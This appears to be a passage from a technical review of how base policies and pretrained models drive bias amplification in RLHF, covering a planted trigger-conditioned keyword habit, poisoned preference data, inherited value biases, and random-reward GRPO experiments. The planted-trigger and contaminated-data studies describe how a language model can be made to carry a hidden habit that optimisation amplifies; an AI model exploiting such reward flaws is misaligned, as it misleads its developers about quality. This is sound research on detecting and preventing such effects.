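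It also isn't clear that stronger optimisation would keep making the keyword more common. All four public reward models score a good answer without the keyword higher than a similar one with it. If the base policy ever writes such keyword-free answers, they could reverse the rise under enough optimisation, as the rare high-scoring corrections did in the sycophancy example. Hahm and colleagues used these reward models only for best-of-N, with N up to 16, so we can't tell from their results whether reinforcement learning would eventually make the keyword less common.

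### Removing one ingredient at a time

Hahm and colleagues next trained policies in which the keyword had less to do with quality. When answers with and without the keyword were about equally good, best-of-N did not raise the keyword rate. In 5.74% of the preference pairs, only the chosen response mentioned AI, and in 9.21%, only the rejected one did. This is the best evidence that the correlation between the keyword and quality drives the effect.

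When answers with the keyword were only slightly better, the rate still rose from 11.0% to 33.2% at N = 16. Only the quality difference was small in this setting, which Hahm and colleagues call a weak correlation. The keyword was in the chosen response alone in 22.56% of pairs and in the rejected response alone in 0.66%, so when only one response had the keyword, that response was chosen 97% of the time. A ranking doesn't record how much better the chosen response is, so a small, consistent advantage looks much like a large one in the labels.

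The effect did not require the trigger. A policy trained only in the second stage mentioned AI in about half of its responses, with or without "can you" in the prompt, and best-of-16 sampling raised its rate from 45.4% to 97.2%. The effect also did not depend on HH-RLHF. Hahm and colleagues repeated the labelling, reward modelling and best-of-N sampling with prompts from three other datasets, and the keyword rate rose each time. When they built the policy from Llama-3.1-8B instead of Qwen, the rate rose from 24.4% to 78.2%.

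The remaining control reverses the test with the public reward models by giving the contaminated preference data to a clean policy. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on ordinary conversations, trained reward models on the contaminated pairs, and ran PPO. The keyword rate rose again, but much less. With the earlier results, this nearly completes a two-by-two experiment:

| Base policy | Reward model | Method | Share of responses mentioning AI |
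|---|---|---|---|
| Has the habit | Trained on contaminated pairs | PPO | 19% → 100% |
| Has the habit | Public, dislikes the keyword | Best-of-N | Rises with N |
| Clean | Trained on contaminated pairs | PPO | 10% → 21% (Qwen3-4B); 11% → 15% (Llama-3.2-3B) |
| Clean | Public (SARM) | Best-of-N, from N = 4 to 16 | 16% → 13% (Qwen3-4B); 18% → 15% (Llama-3.2-3B) |

Either source can raise the keyword rate on its own, and the largest increase came when both were present. Subtracting one row from another doesn't give each source's share, because the rows use different models and methods. The figures for clean policies under PPO also come from the checkpoint with the best response quality, which may not be where the keyword rate peaked. Measuring the interaction would require running all four combinations with the same model size, algorithm and optimisation pressure.

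A small share of biased preference pairs may be enough to cause amplification. Hahm and colleagues took the original HH-RLHF data and mixed in pairs in which only the chosen response mentioned AI. Best-of-N began to amplify the keyword once these pairs made up 5% of the total.

### Attempts to stop it

Three types of reward model designed to resist irrelevant cues did not solve the problem. InfoRM discards information that doesn't help predict preferences, but in this data the keyword predicts them very well. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, which doesn't help much if they all learn the same bias. RRM adds training pairs in which a good answer to a different prompt loses, to keep the reward model from favoring a feature regardless of the prompt.

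With WARM, PPO still drove the keyword rate to 1.0. With InfoRM and RRM, the rate peaked at 0.59 and 0.67, but quality also improved less. Judged by GPT-4.1, the policies trained with InfoRM and RRM had win rates against the original policy of at most 0.64 and 0.70, compared with over 0.9 for WARM. Under best-of-N, all three methods gave almost identical results, and the keyword rate rose with each.

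InfoRM scored the version with the keyword higher in 87.0% of matched pairs, more often than the ordinary reward model did, yet the keyword spread more slowly under InfoRM.

Hahm and colleagues also tried iterated RLHF, in which developers collect new preferences on the optimised policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimise again. They pooled the preference data from all rounds and started each round from the initial policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, had found both choices robust in simulations, although most of their gains levelled off after three rounds.

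Here, the keyword spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. Its spread slowed in the fourth round and was largely suppressed in the fifth. By then, both responses mentioned AI in 64.5% of the pooled pairs, up from 3.1%, and a reward model can't learn from such pairs that the keyword wins. But quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round, so some of the suppression may reflect weaker optimisation. The new data also diluted the correlation without correcting it. When only one response in a pair mentioned AI, that response still won more than 99% of the time.

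Hahm and colleagues conclude on their project page for *Alignment Tampering* that changing the reward model is not enough, and developers probably need to separate quality from the unwanted trait when they generate responses, label them or optimise. The control with equal quality supports this, but it relied on knowing the trait in advance.

The paper also proposes finding prompts where the habit operates by checking whether the policy's responses fall into two distinct clusters with different rewards. This check flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the policy with the planted habit and 2 of 200 for an ordinary policy, but more than half of the flagged prompts did not contain the trigger.

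### How often a base policy is the source

Hahm and colleagues planted the correlation, so their experiments show that a base policy can be the source of a bias, but not how often this happens. They say that whether it happens in ordinary training is an open question. Their main policy is also an extreme case, since few real models choose between a good answer with a verbal tic and an instruction to do something dangerous.

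Correlations in real preference data are much weaker. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the training data of several widely used reward models. Annotators chose the response with list-style formatting 65.5% of the time when only one response had it, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it. Even Hahm's "weak" condition, at 97%, is far above this range. Mild correlations may still do harm. On matched pairs that differed in jargon, reward models trained on this data disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

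Strong correlations can arise without anyone planting them when the chosen and rejected responses come from different models. Some developers build DPO data by always choosing a larger model's response over a smaller one's, as in the OLMo 3 data that Blank and colleagues studied. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a stylistic feature of such data identifies the chosen response with accuracy ½ + ½·|p_c − p_r|, where p_c and p_r are the rates at which the larger and smaller models use the feature. If the larger model uses headings in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, headings alone identify the chosen response 75% of the time, and collecting more data doesn't lower that figure. This correlation comes from how developers pair the models, whereas Hahm's mechanism requires a correlation among the responses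 of a single policy.

A trait already present in a model doesn't necessarily grow with further training. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained them on their own outputs. Under supervised fine-tuning, the traits mostly persisted or faded. They grew reliably only under DPO when each round continued from the previous one and the latest model's responses were always chosen over the initial model's. In that setup, the trait predicts which response is chosen, much as quality does in Hahm's experiments.

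Results from Hahm's clean models weakly suggest that the correlation can occur naturally. These models initially mentioned AI in 10.0% and 11.0% of responses, and in 15.6% and 17.6% when SARM picked the best of four. Hahm and colleagues note only that the rates fell as N grew from 4 to 16, and they don't report the rate at N = 1 for this test. If the initial figures are comparable, these models' better answers also mentioned AI more often, perhaps because safe refusals tend to begin with a phrase like "As an AI".

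## Swapping the pretrained model while keeping the training data fixed

Hahm and colleagues planted their keyword habit, but pretrained models also have tendencies that nobody planted, which reward models built on them may inherit. The differences that Fein and colleagues found among the three Skywork reward models hinted at this, but one of the models is far smaller than the others, and the audit wasn't designed to isolate the pretrained model's contribution. Training different pretrained models on the same data is a better test.

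### One-word answers from ten reward models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, study how reward models score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Their method, exhaustive token search, uses the reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as the whole response to the question. The resulting ranking doesn't depend on what a policy writes. In earlier work with this method, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

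To measure such differences, they used a dictionary from psychology that lists words for agency (individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "family"). They took ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3, and compared the median ranks of agency and communion words across 54 questions, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

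When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. A reward model that simply scored certain words highly, whatever the question, would not show this reversal. Most results from a second dictionary, of moral terms, did not reverse. For example, Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher for both kinds of question, which looks more like a tendency to score those words highly than an evaluation of authority.

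The differences are medium-sized (a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43) and only relative, since both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. It is debatable whether either preference is a fault, but the result is useful here because the preference's origin can be traced.

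However, comparing the ten released models can't establish the origin, because they also differ in size, datasets and training methods. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

### Tracing the preference to the language models

If the reward models inherited this preference, the language models they started from should have it too. Christian and colleagues examined the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to the dictionary's nouns as answers. They found the same pattern, including the reversal, in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions, so instruction tuning can't be the only source of the preference.

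They also compared the models through the formula for the KL-regularised optimum. Solved for the reward, it becomes

r(x,y) = β · log[ π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x) ] + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. Any two models therefore define an implicit reward, the one that would turn the first model into the second. In practice the raw log-ratio is dominated by junk tokens that both models almost never produce, so they weight it by the average of the two probabilities. With p for a token's probability under Gemma and q for its probability under Llama, the score is

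½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

As a check, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and this score ranked all ten highest. In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" ranked first out of about 85,500 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models they tried, up to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, but larger models may concentrate more of their probability on one answer, which would also widen the gap.

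### The same preference data on different models

For the controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the same preference pairs, learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data for both. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same.

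They next varied the amount of data, using between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The choice of dataset made little difference, but adding pairs narrowed the gap between Gemma and Llama, and it took about 100,000 to close most of it.

That figure doesn't apply to other models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from both of the others after training on the largest dataset. On the Skywork pairs, the gap seemed to widen. Another team's Gemma- and Llama-based reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's training method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, and it may preserve the model's preferences too.

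One plausible reason for this persistence is that preference datasets contain few comparisons that bear on love versus freedom, so training does little to change the preference the model started with. If so, the starting model should matter most where the preference data give the least guidance. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report some results in *RewardBench 2* that fit this idea. They trained reward models from several starting models on two preference datasets, Tulu and Skywork, and tested them on six kinds of task. In the factuality task, the reward model must pick the one accurate response out of four. The "ties" task asks questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and penalises arbitrary preferences among them.

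| Reward model's starting point | Factuality, Tulu data | Factuality, Skywork data | Ties, Tulu data | Ties, Skywork data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 74.3 | 62.9 | 56.1 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 75.4 | 62.5 | 69.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 69.1 | 60.6 | 62.4 | 56.0 |

Whether the dataset or the starting model matters more depends on what is measured. Changing the dataset moves the factuality score by 8 to 13 points, more than changing the starting model does. On ties, changing the starting model moves the score by 13 to 15 points, and changing the dataset moves it by at most about 6. Each figure comes from the best of several runs, so small differences mean little.

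The table also shows that an effect of the starting model can come from post-training rather than pretraining. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained model, so the difference of about 13 points between them on ties must come from post-training. The controlled runs by Christian and colleagues also began from instruction-tuned models, so changing the starting model changed both the pretraining and the developer's instruction tuning. The case for pretraining depends on both those runs and the word probabilities of the pretrained models.

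### Crossing two pretrained models with two instruction datasets

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran a fuller version of this design, but with supervised fine-tuning and no reward model. Their results therefore concern the kind of model used as a base policy.

The study tested for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors psychologists have described in human judgement. They include anchoring, the framing effect, loss aversion, stereotyping and belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Each test compares a model's answers to a neutral question and to a version designed to trigger the bias. For anchoring, the neutral version asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other version first asks whether it should be more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, with positive scores for the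 bias people typically show and negative scores for its opposite.

The two pretrained models were OLMo-7B and T5-11B, an older model from Google. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on a dataset of conversations called Tulu-2, and T5's developers had used Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The released versions differ sharply on some biases. For belief bias on logically valid arguments, OLMo scores −0.32 and T5 scores 0.50. But we can't tell why from this comparison, because the two models differ in both pretraining and instruction data.

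Itzhak and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each pretrained model on each dataset, which they call cross-tuning. They ran every combination with three random seeds, for twelve runs in all. The seed sets the order of the training examples and the initial values of the newly added weights, neither of which a developer would normally think of as a choice. The scores for individual runs show what each part of the design contributes:

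| Bias | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.12, 0.15, 0.31 | −0.07, −0.03, −0.16 | 0.30, 0.02, 0.19 | 0.01, −0.05, −0.02 |
| Status-quo bias | −0.53, −0.44, 0.27 | 0.02, 0.03, −0.02 | 0.04, −0.04, −0.06 | −0.01, 0.05, 0.52 |

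Belief bias is negative in all six OLMo runs and positive in all six T5 runs on both datasets, so the instruction data can't explain why the released models have opposite signs. Loss aversion varies with the dataset instead, and is higher after training on Tulu-2 than on Flan for both pretrained models.

Status-quo bias shows why multiple seeds are necessary. Someone who ran only the first seed would have concluded that Tulu-2 gives OLMo a strong preference for change, and someone who ran only the third would have concluded the opposite. Accuracy on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, ranged only from 0.45 to 0.46 across the three runs, so checking general ability would not have revealed the difference. For the reward models they trained, Christian and colleagues report one run for each combination of model and data, so those results have the same weakness. They found similar gaps across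 two datasets and several amounts of data, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't measure how much a gap varies by chance.

Only three of the 32 biases separate the twelve runs without overlap. Belief bias and the framing effect separate them by pretrained model, and loss aversion separates them by dataset. The loss aversion result may be due to chance. If neither factor mattered, any one bias would have a 1 in 462 chance of separating the runs by dataset without overlap, so at least one of the 32 would do so about 7% of the time.

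Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space and measured the distances between models. Models that share a pretrained model are on average 1.18 apart, against 1.33 for models that don't. Sharing instruction data makes less difference, with an average distance of 1.24 for models that share it and 1.28 for models that don't. The researchers also computed a silhouette score, which compares each model's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups and 0 means no separation. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by dataset scored 0.028, while random groups averaged 0.014.

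They conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. The comparison favours the pretrained model over the dataset, but a silhouette score of 0.104 means the groups overlap heavily. When they compared the models on individual scenarios rather than on average scores, grouping by dataset also did significantly better than chance, though worse than grouping by pretrained model.

OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, not just in their pretraining text. Each kept its own fine-tuning settings, with about 5,500 training steps for OLMo and 16,000 for T5, which could partly explain why runs from the same pretrained model resemble one another. Christian and colleagues avoided this problem by using identical settings. Itzhak and colleagues partly address it with a second comparison, of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are the same size. They used versions that other people had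 fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on another set of conversations, and again found that models grouped mainly by pretrained model.

On valid arguments, the pretrained models showed almost no belief bias before fine-tuning (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5), although the paper's title could suggest otherwise. The bias appeared during fine-tuning, in a direction that depended on the pretrained model. Itzhak and colleagues explain this with a "latent bias" that fine-tuning brings out, but they don't measure it directly. Alternatively, the pretrained models may have been too poor at answering questions in this format for a bias to show, since they scored 28.6% and 23.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

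### When the policy and the reward model are related

In a standard pipeline, the pretrained model's tendencies can enter twice, through the policy and through the reward model. If a developer builds both on Gemma, the policy starts out more likely to write "Love" and is trained against a reward model that scores "Love" more highly. The two effects multiply in the formula for the optimal policy. Christian and colleagues point out that methods for reducing the bias that the KL penalty carries over from the base policy therefore address only one of these effects. They did not train policies, so they haven't shown how large the combined effect is.

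The best evidence that the pairing of policy and reward model matters is about policy quality and comes from *RewardBench 2*. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO against 17 different reward models and averaged the policy's scores on nine benchmarks. A reward model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT raised the average from 54.1 to 60.4. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the same preference data and training settings, raised it to only 54.5 and 55.8. Yet in best-of-16 sampling from the same policy, the Llama-based reward models did better, averaging 56.4 and 55.7 on a slightly different set of benchmarks, compared with 53.8 for the Tulu-based one.

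So the Llama-based reward models were good at choosing among the responses that the policy wrote before training, and the problem appeared only when PPO trained against them. Perhaps the policy moved towards responses that an unrelated reward model scores less reliably. Or the reward models' scores may be on different scales, in which case the same β would mean different optimisation pressure. Malik and colleagues repeated the PPO runs with β at 0.0325 instead of 0.05 and still found a gap, but that change would correct only a modest difference in scale.

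Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pretrained model, so the mismatch must lie in their post-training. Sharing a pretrained model was evidently not enough for PPO to work well. However, the experiment used only one base policy. A benefit from matching is an interaction between the policy and the reward model, and showing one would also require training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against both kinds of reward model. Without those runs, it remains possible that Tulu-based reward models work better with PPO whatever the policy.

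Fein and colleagues suggest that a reward model may favour the style of the language model it was built on and so score a related policy too highly. Inflated scores alone can't explain the improvement with PPO, because that improvement was measured on benchmarks. But those benchmarks mostly test skills such as maths and instruction following, so matching the reward model to the policy could improve benchmark results and still make the policy worse in ways they don't measure.

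Malik and colleagues found some evidence of such favouritism. They had their reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and each reward model tended to rank responses from its own model family slightly higher than other reward models did. This held even when they separated the reward models by preference data.

For a finer measure of style, Fein and colleagues calculated how likely each of 4,800 responses was under one language model compared with the median of nine others, then correlated that relative likelihood with the reward. They did this for ten language models and five reward models. The correlations averaged only 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute size, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in reward ranks, although the strongest reached 0.37.

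These correlations don't track which model each reward model was built on. All five reward models, including the one built on DeBERTa, gave higher rewards to text in the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct than in any other model's style. For the four reward models whose starting models were among the ten, the correlation between reward and the starting model's style ranged from −0.05 to 0.19. The shared pattern more likely comes from the preference data or from text quality, which this analysis doesn't control for.

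Even real favouritism wouldn't necessarily change what a policy learns. Since only score differences count, it matters only if some of the policy's responses get a larger bonus than others. Suppose the bonus grows with how likely the response is under the base policy, so that the reward is r₀(x,y) + c · log π_base(y|x), where r₀ is the score without favouritism. The optimum is then

π\*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^(1 + c/β) · exp( r₀(x,y)/β )

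When c equals β, the exponent is 2. Suppose there are two possible answers with equal r₀. If the base policy gives one of them 80% of the time, the optimised policy gives it 94% of the time. Traits that were already common in the base policy's answers would become more common, even though the reward model doesn't reward those traits themselves. Because c is divided by β, a weak bonus could have a large effect under strong optimisation.

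None of these studies trained the same policy against related and unrelated reward models and then measured a trait such as flattery or length. One practical obstacle is that PPO is complicated to implement when the policy and reward model use different tokenizers. Malik and colleagues therefore used only reward models with the same tokenizer as their policy, which ruled out pairing their Llama-derived policy with a reward model built on Qwen.

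## Training on random rewards

Another kind of experiment keeps the pretrained model fixed, rather than swapping it, and removes the information from the reward. If a coin flip decides each response's reward, every response has the same expected reward, so no trait has a reward gap. This constant cancels out of the formula for the KL-regularised optimum, which leaves the base policy as the optimum. If a trait still grows, the growth must come from the base policy, the algorithm, the prompts or chance rather than from the reward.

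Chance can have a large effect, because the random rewards in any one run happen to favour some responses over others, and the policy learns from them. The relevant measure is therefore the average change over many seeds.

### Five rewards for one model

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. They compared the usual reward, an automatic check of the final answer, with four substitutes. They measured accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, on which the model scored 49.4% before this training.

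| A response earns a reward of 1 if | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | +29.1 |
| its answer matches the model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| its answer matches a label known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| a coin flip comes up heads | +21.4 |
| it puts something in the box meant for the final answer | +13.8 |

Only the random reward carries no information about the response. Rewarding boxed answers teaches the expected format, and Shao and colleagues suspect that rewarding incorrect labels helps because many are close to the right answer. Randomly rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of responses eventually gave similar gains. Rewarding none gave no change, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

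Other model families did not respond this way. OLMo2-7B, which started at 9.0%, improved substantially only when the reward was correct, and the Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the uninformative and misleading rewards. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended, where the substitute rewards changed its accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

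The result most relevant to bias amplification is that random rewards made the model write Python code more often, without any reward for doing so. Before training, 65.0% of its answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although it could not run code and had to make up the output. Under random rewards that share rose to 95.6%, a roughly twelvefold increase in the odds.

Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%, so the habit of writing code could raise accuracy. If those two rates had stayed fixed, the extra code would account for about 10 of the 21.4 points. Shao and colleagues also tested the habit by making models start their answers with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 15.0 points without any training, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of amplification. Random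 rewards could strengthen a Llama model's habits just as much and leave its score flat or lower, because those habits don't help with maths.

### How clipping could favour likely responses

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a part of GRPO called clipping. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, 16 in their runs, and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then updates the policy several times on the same batch (eight times, going by their batch sizes). After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses, so GRPO tracks how far each token's probability has moved:

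R = π_new(token) / π_old(token)

Clipping stops an update from pushing R further from 1 once R differs from 1 by more than a set amount ε. With the usual ε of 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

Under random rewards, a token is as likely to be pushed up as down, and the upward and downward pushes are equally strong on average, so they cancel when there is no clipping or when R is between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, clipping discards the upward pushes and keeps the downward ones. Below 0.8 it does the reverse, so the average effect of clipping is to pull the model back towards the old policy.

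That pull affects likely and unlikely tokens differently, because a probability can't exceed 1. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, so the downward pull never acts on it, but the upward pull still acts if its probability falls below 0.68. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. Over many batches, tokens that were already likely should therefore tend to become more likely.

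To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code in one setup, and in two others they changed the batch sizes so that each batch got only one update and R stayed at 1. The model trained with clipping gained about 21 points and wrote more code. The models trained without it showed no robust improvement over 650 steps. But when the researchers repeated the unclipped training with other seeds, the results varied widely, and some runs improved a lot by chance.

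Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to compare algorithms. RLOO and REBEL, which are designed to follow the true gradient of the reward, left the accuracy of a Qwen maths model flat. PPO and GRPO, which both clip, changed it considerably, and GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another. The researchers also tested GRPO and a plain policy-gradient method on a choice between two equally good options, with no language model involved. GRPO drifted towards whichever option it was more likely to choose at the start, while the policy-gradient method did not.

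### The case against clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same settings in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and got nearly the opposite result. Their unclipped runs often improved, and clipped runs sometimes declined. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping can't explain the gains.

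The calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares average sizes. Under random rewards, the ordinary signal points in a different direction at each update and largely cancels over hundreds of updates, while a small correction that always points the same way would add up.

Chen and colleagues did find that clipping has a consistent effect on the policy's entropy (a measure of how varied its outputs are), which fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in both cases. So clipping may well concentrate a policy on its existing behaviors, as Shao and colleagues argue, without causing the improvement in accuracy. That concentration matters more than the accuracy gain when tracing a bias.

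Their own explanation is that strong models benefit from random rewards and weak ones don't. When most of a model's responses are correct, random rewards reinforce fewer wrong ones. They define the damage as the training signal that correct responses should have received but didn't. If n of G responses are correct, the expected damage is n(G − n)/G, which is the same for a model with 4 correct responses out of 16 as for one with 12. The expected damage also equals the entire signal that a perfect reward would have given, but this only confirms that random rewards provide no signal about correctness on average. The formula helps explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, but not why it rises.

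In their experiments, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 training steps without clipping, then collapsed. The model also improved with clipping, so the effect is not unique to Qwen.

### Had Qwen seen the test?

Wu and colleagues instead propose that Qwen had memorised the test. They showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. It completed none of the problems from a benchmark released after the model.

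They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic that it could not have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable improvement. Part of the original gain also seems to come from how the model was tested. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores much lower when prompted with the official chat template, and Wu and colleagues found that training mostly restored the score it had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also list *Spurious Rewards* among papers whose reported scores differ from official or standardised results.

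Wu and colleagues argue that memorisation made the correct answers likely and that clipping then made them more likely. Tokens in their hardest arithmetic problems typically had a probability of about 0.5. At that probability, updates can reach the upper clipping limit of 0.6, and the bias mostly disappears. They disagree with Shao and colleagues mainly about whether GRPO amplified memorised answers or a habit of writing code.

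Chen and colleagues reply that a smaller Qwen maths model, also potentially contaminated, did not make similar gains. This suggests that contamination alone is not enough to produce the gains, but it doesn't show that they are possible without it. The Llama model that did improve doesn't show this either, because both its base model and its teacher model show signs of contamination with MATH-500.

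### The same responses, two different models

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. The experiments used synthetic maths problems and two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in "mid-training", the next stage, when the developers switch to a smaller, curated mix of data. Each checkpoint generated a set of responses. Mao and colleagues assigned the responses random rewards, then trained each checkpoint on each set, with 16 runs per combination.

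| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

Within each pair of rows, the two checkpoints received the same responses and rewards, so the difference in gains must come from the checkpoint. The quality of the sampled responses, which is central to Chen's explanation, can't account for it. The effect of the checkpoint also depended on the responses. The mid-training checkpoint gained 3.9 points more than the other when both trained on the first set of responses and 10.8 points more when both trained on the second.

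The table also shows how misleading a single run can be. In the second row, the mean gain over 16 runs is 4.5 points, but one run gained 66.5, so the other 15 gained less than half a point on average.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a set format, a later mid-training checkpoint's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5%. Accuracy never rose above 23% when they removed the instruction too. Random rewards can apparently strengthen whatever behaviour the prompt brings out, even when there is no problem to solve. Some of the accuracy gain may come from better use of the answer format.

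The problems were synthetic, so memorised test questions can't explain all such gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, still calls the cause an open question, partly because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models. There is stronger evidence for the role of the starting model than for the role of clipping, because Mao and colleagues varied the model while holding the responses and rewards fixed.

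### Models that converge on one format

Nobody outside Qwen's developers knows exactly what its pretraining data contained. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own small models on known mixtures of maths data. Three of the datasets had recognisable solution formats, with two different styles of code in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 and ordinary language in OpenMathInstruct2. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning, mostly PPO, and rewarded correct answers. This reward is informative, but it depends only on the answer, so format can affect it only by changing how often the model is right.

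The models quickly converged on one format and largely dropped the others. This was usually, but not always, the format in which the model had been most accurate. One 150-million-parameter model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and switched almost entirely to TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues then pretrained another model with twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 data. It too was more accurate in the TinyGSM format and began with a similar split, yet it converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended up less accurate overall.

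The reward can't fully explain that second result. Equally rewarded responses keep their relative probabilities at the exact optimum, so if two formats were equally accurate on every prompt, a 62 to 28 split would not change. TinyGSM was the more accurate format, so the optimum should, if anything, have favoured it. The near-total convergence on the other format therefore probably came from the path training took.

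Model size also affected the final format. With the same data, a model with 1 billion parameters converged on ordinary language, initially its rarest format. With a larger KL coefficient (0.01 instead of 0.001), a small model still gave some answers in a second format, and its accuracy was about the same.

### Why an early lead can grow

The research group Geodesic built a toy model that shows how the path of training can matter. A policy chooses among a few actions, and each action i has a parameter θᵢ that sets its probability pᵢ through the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ). Following the gradient of the average reward changes each parameter in proportion to

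pᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the action's reward and r̄ is the policy's current average. An action gains more if it is better than average, but also if the policy already chooses it often.

Suppose that actions 1 and 2 both earn the top reward r and a third earns less. The first two have the same advantage, so the likelier one gets the larger update. The logarithm of their ratio changes at the rate

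(p₁ − p₂) · (r − r̄)

This is positive whenever action 1 starts ahead, so its lead keeps growing. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic. For example, suppose the two good actions start with probabilities of 30% and 10% and each get a reward of 1, while the third starts at 60% and gets 0. By the time the third has fallen to 5%, the ratio between the two good actions has grown from 3:1 to about 11:1. At the KL-regularised optimum, it would still be 3:1. The toy model has no KL penalty, and the extra growth comes entirely from the way gradient ascent reaches high reward.

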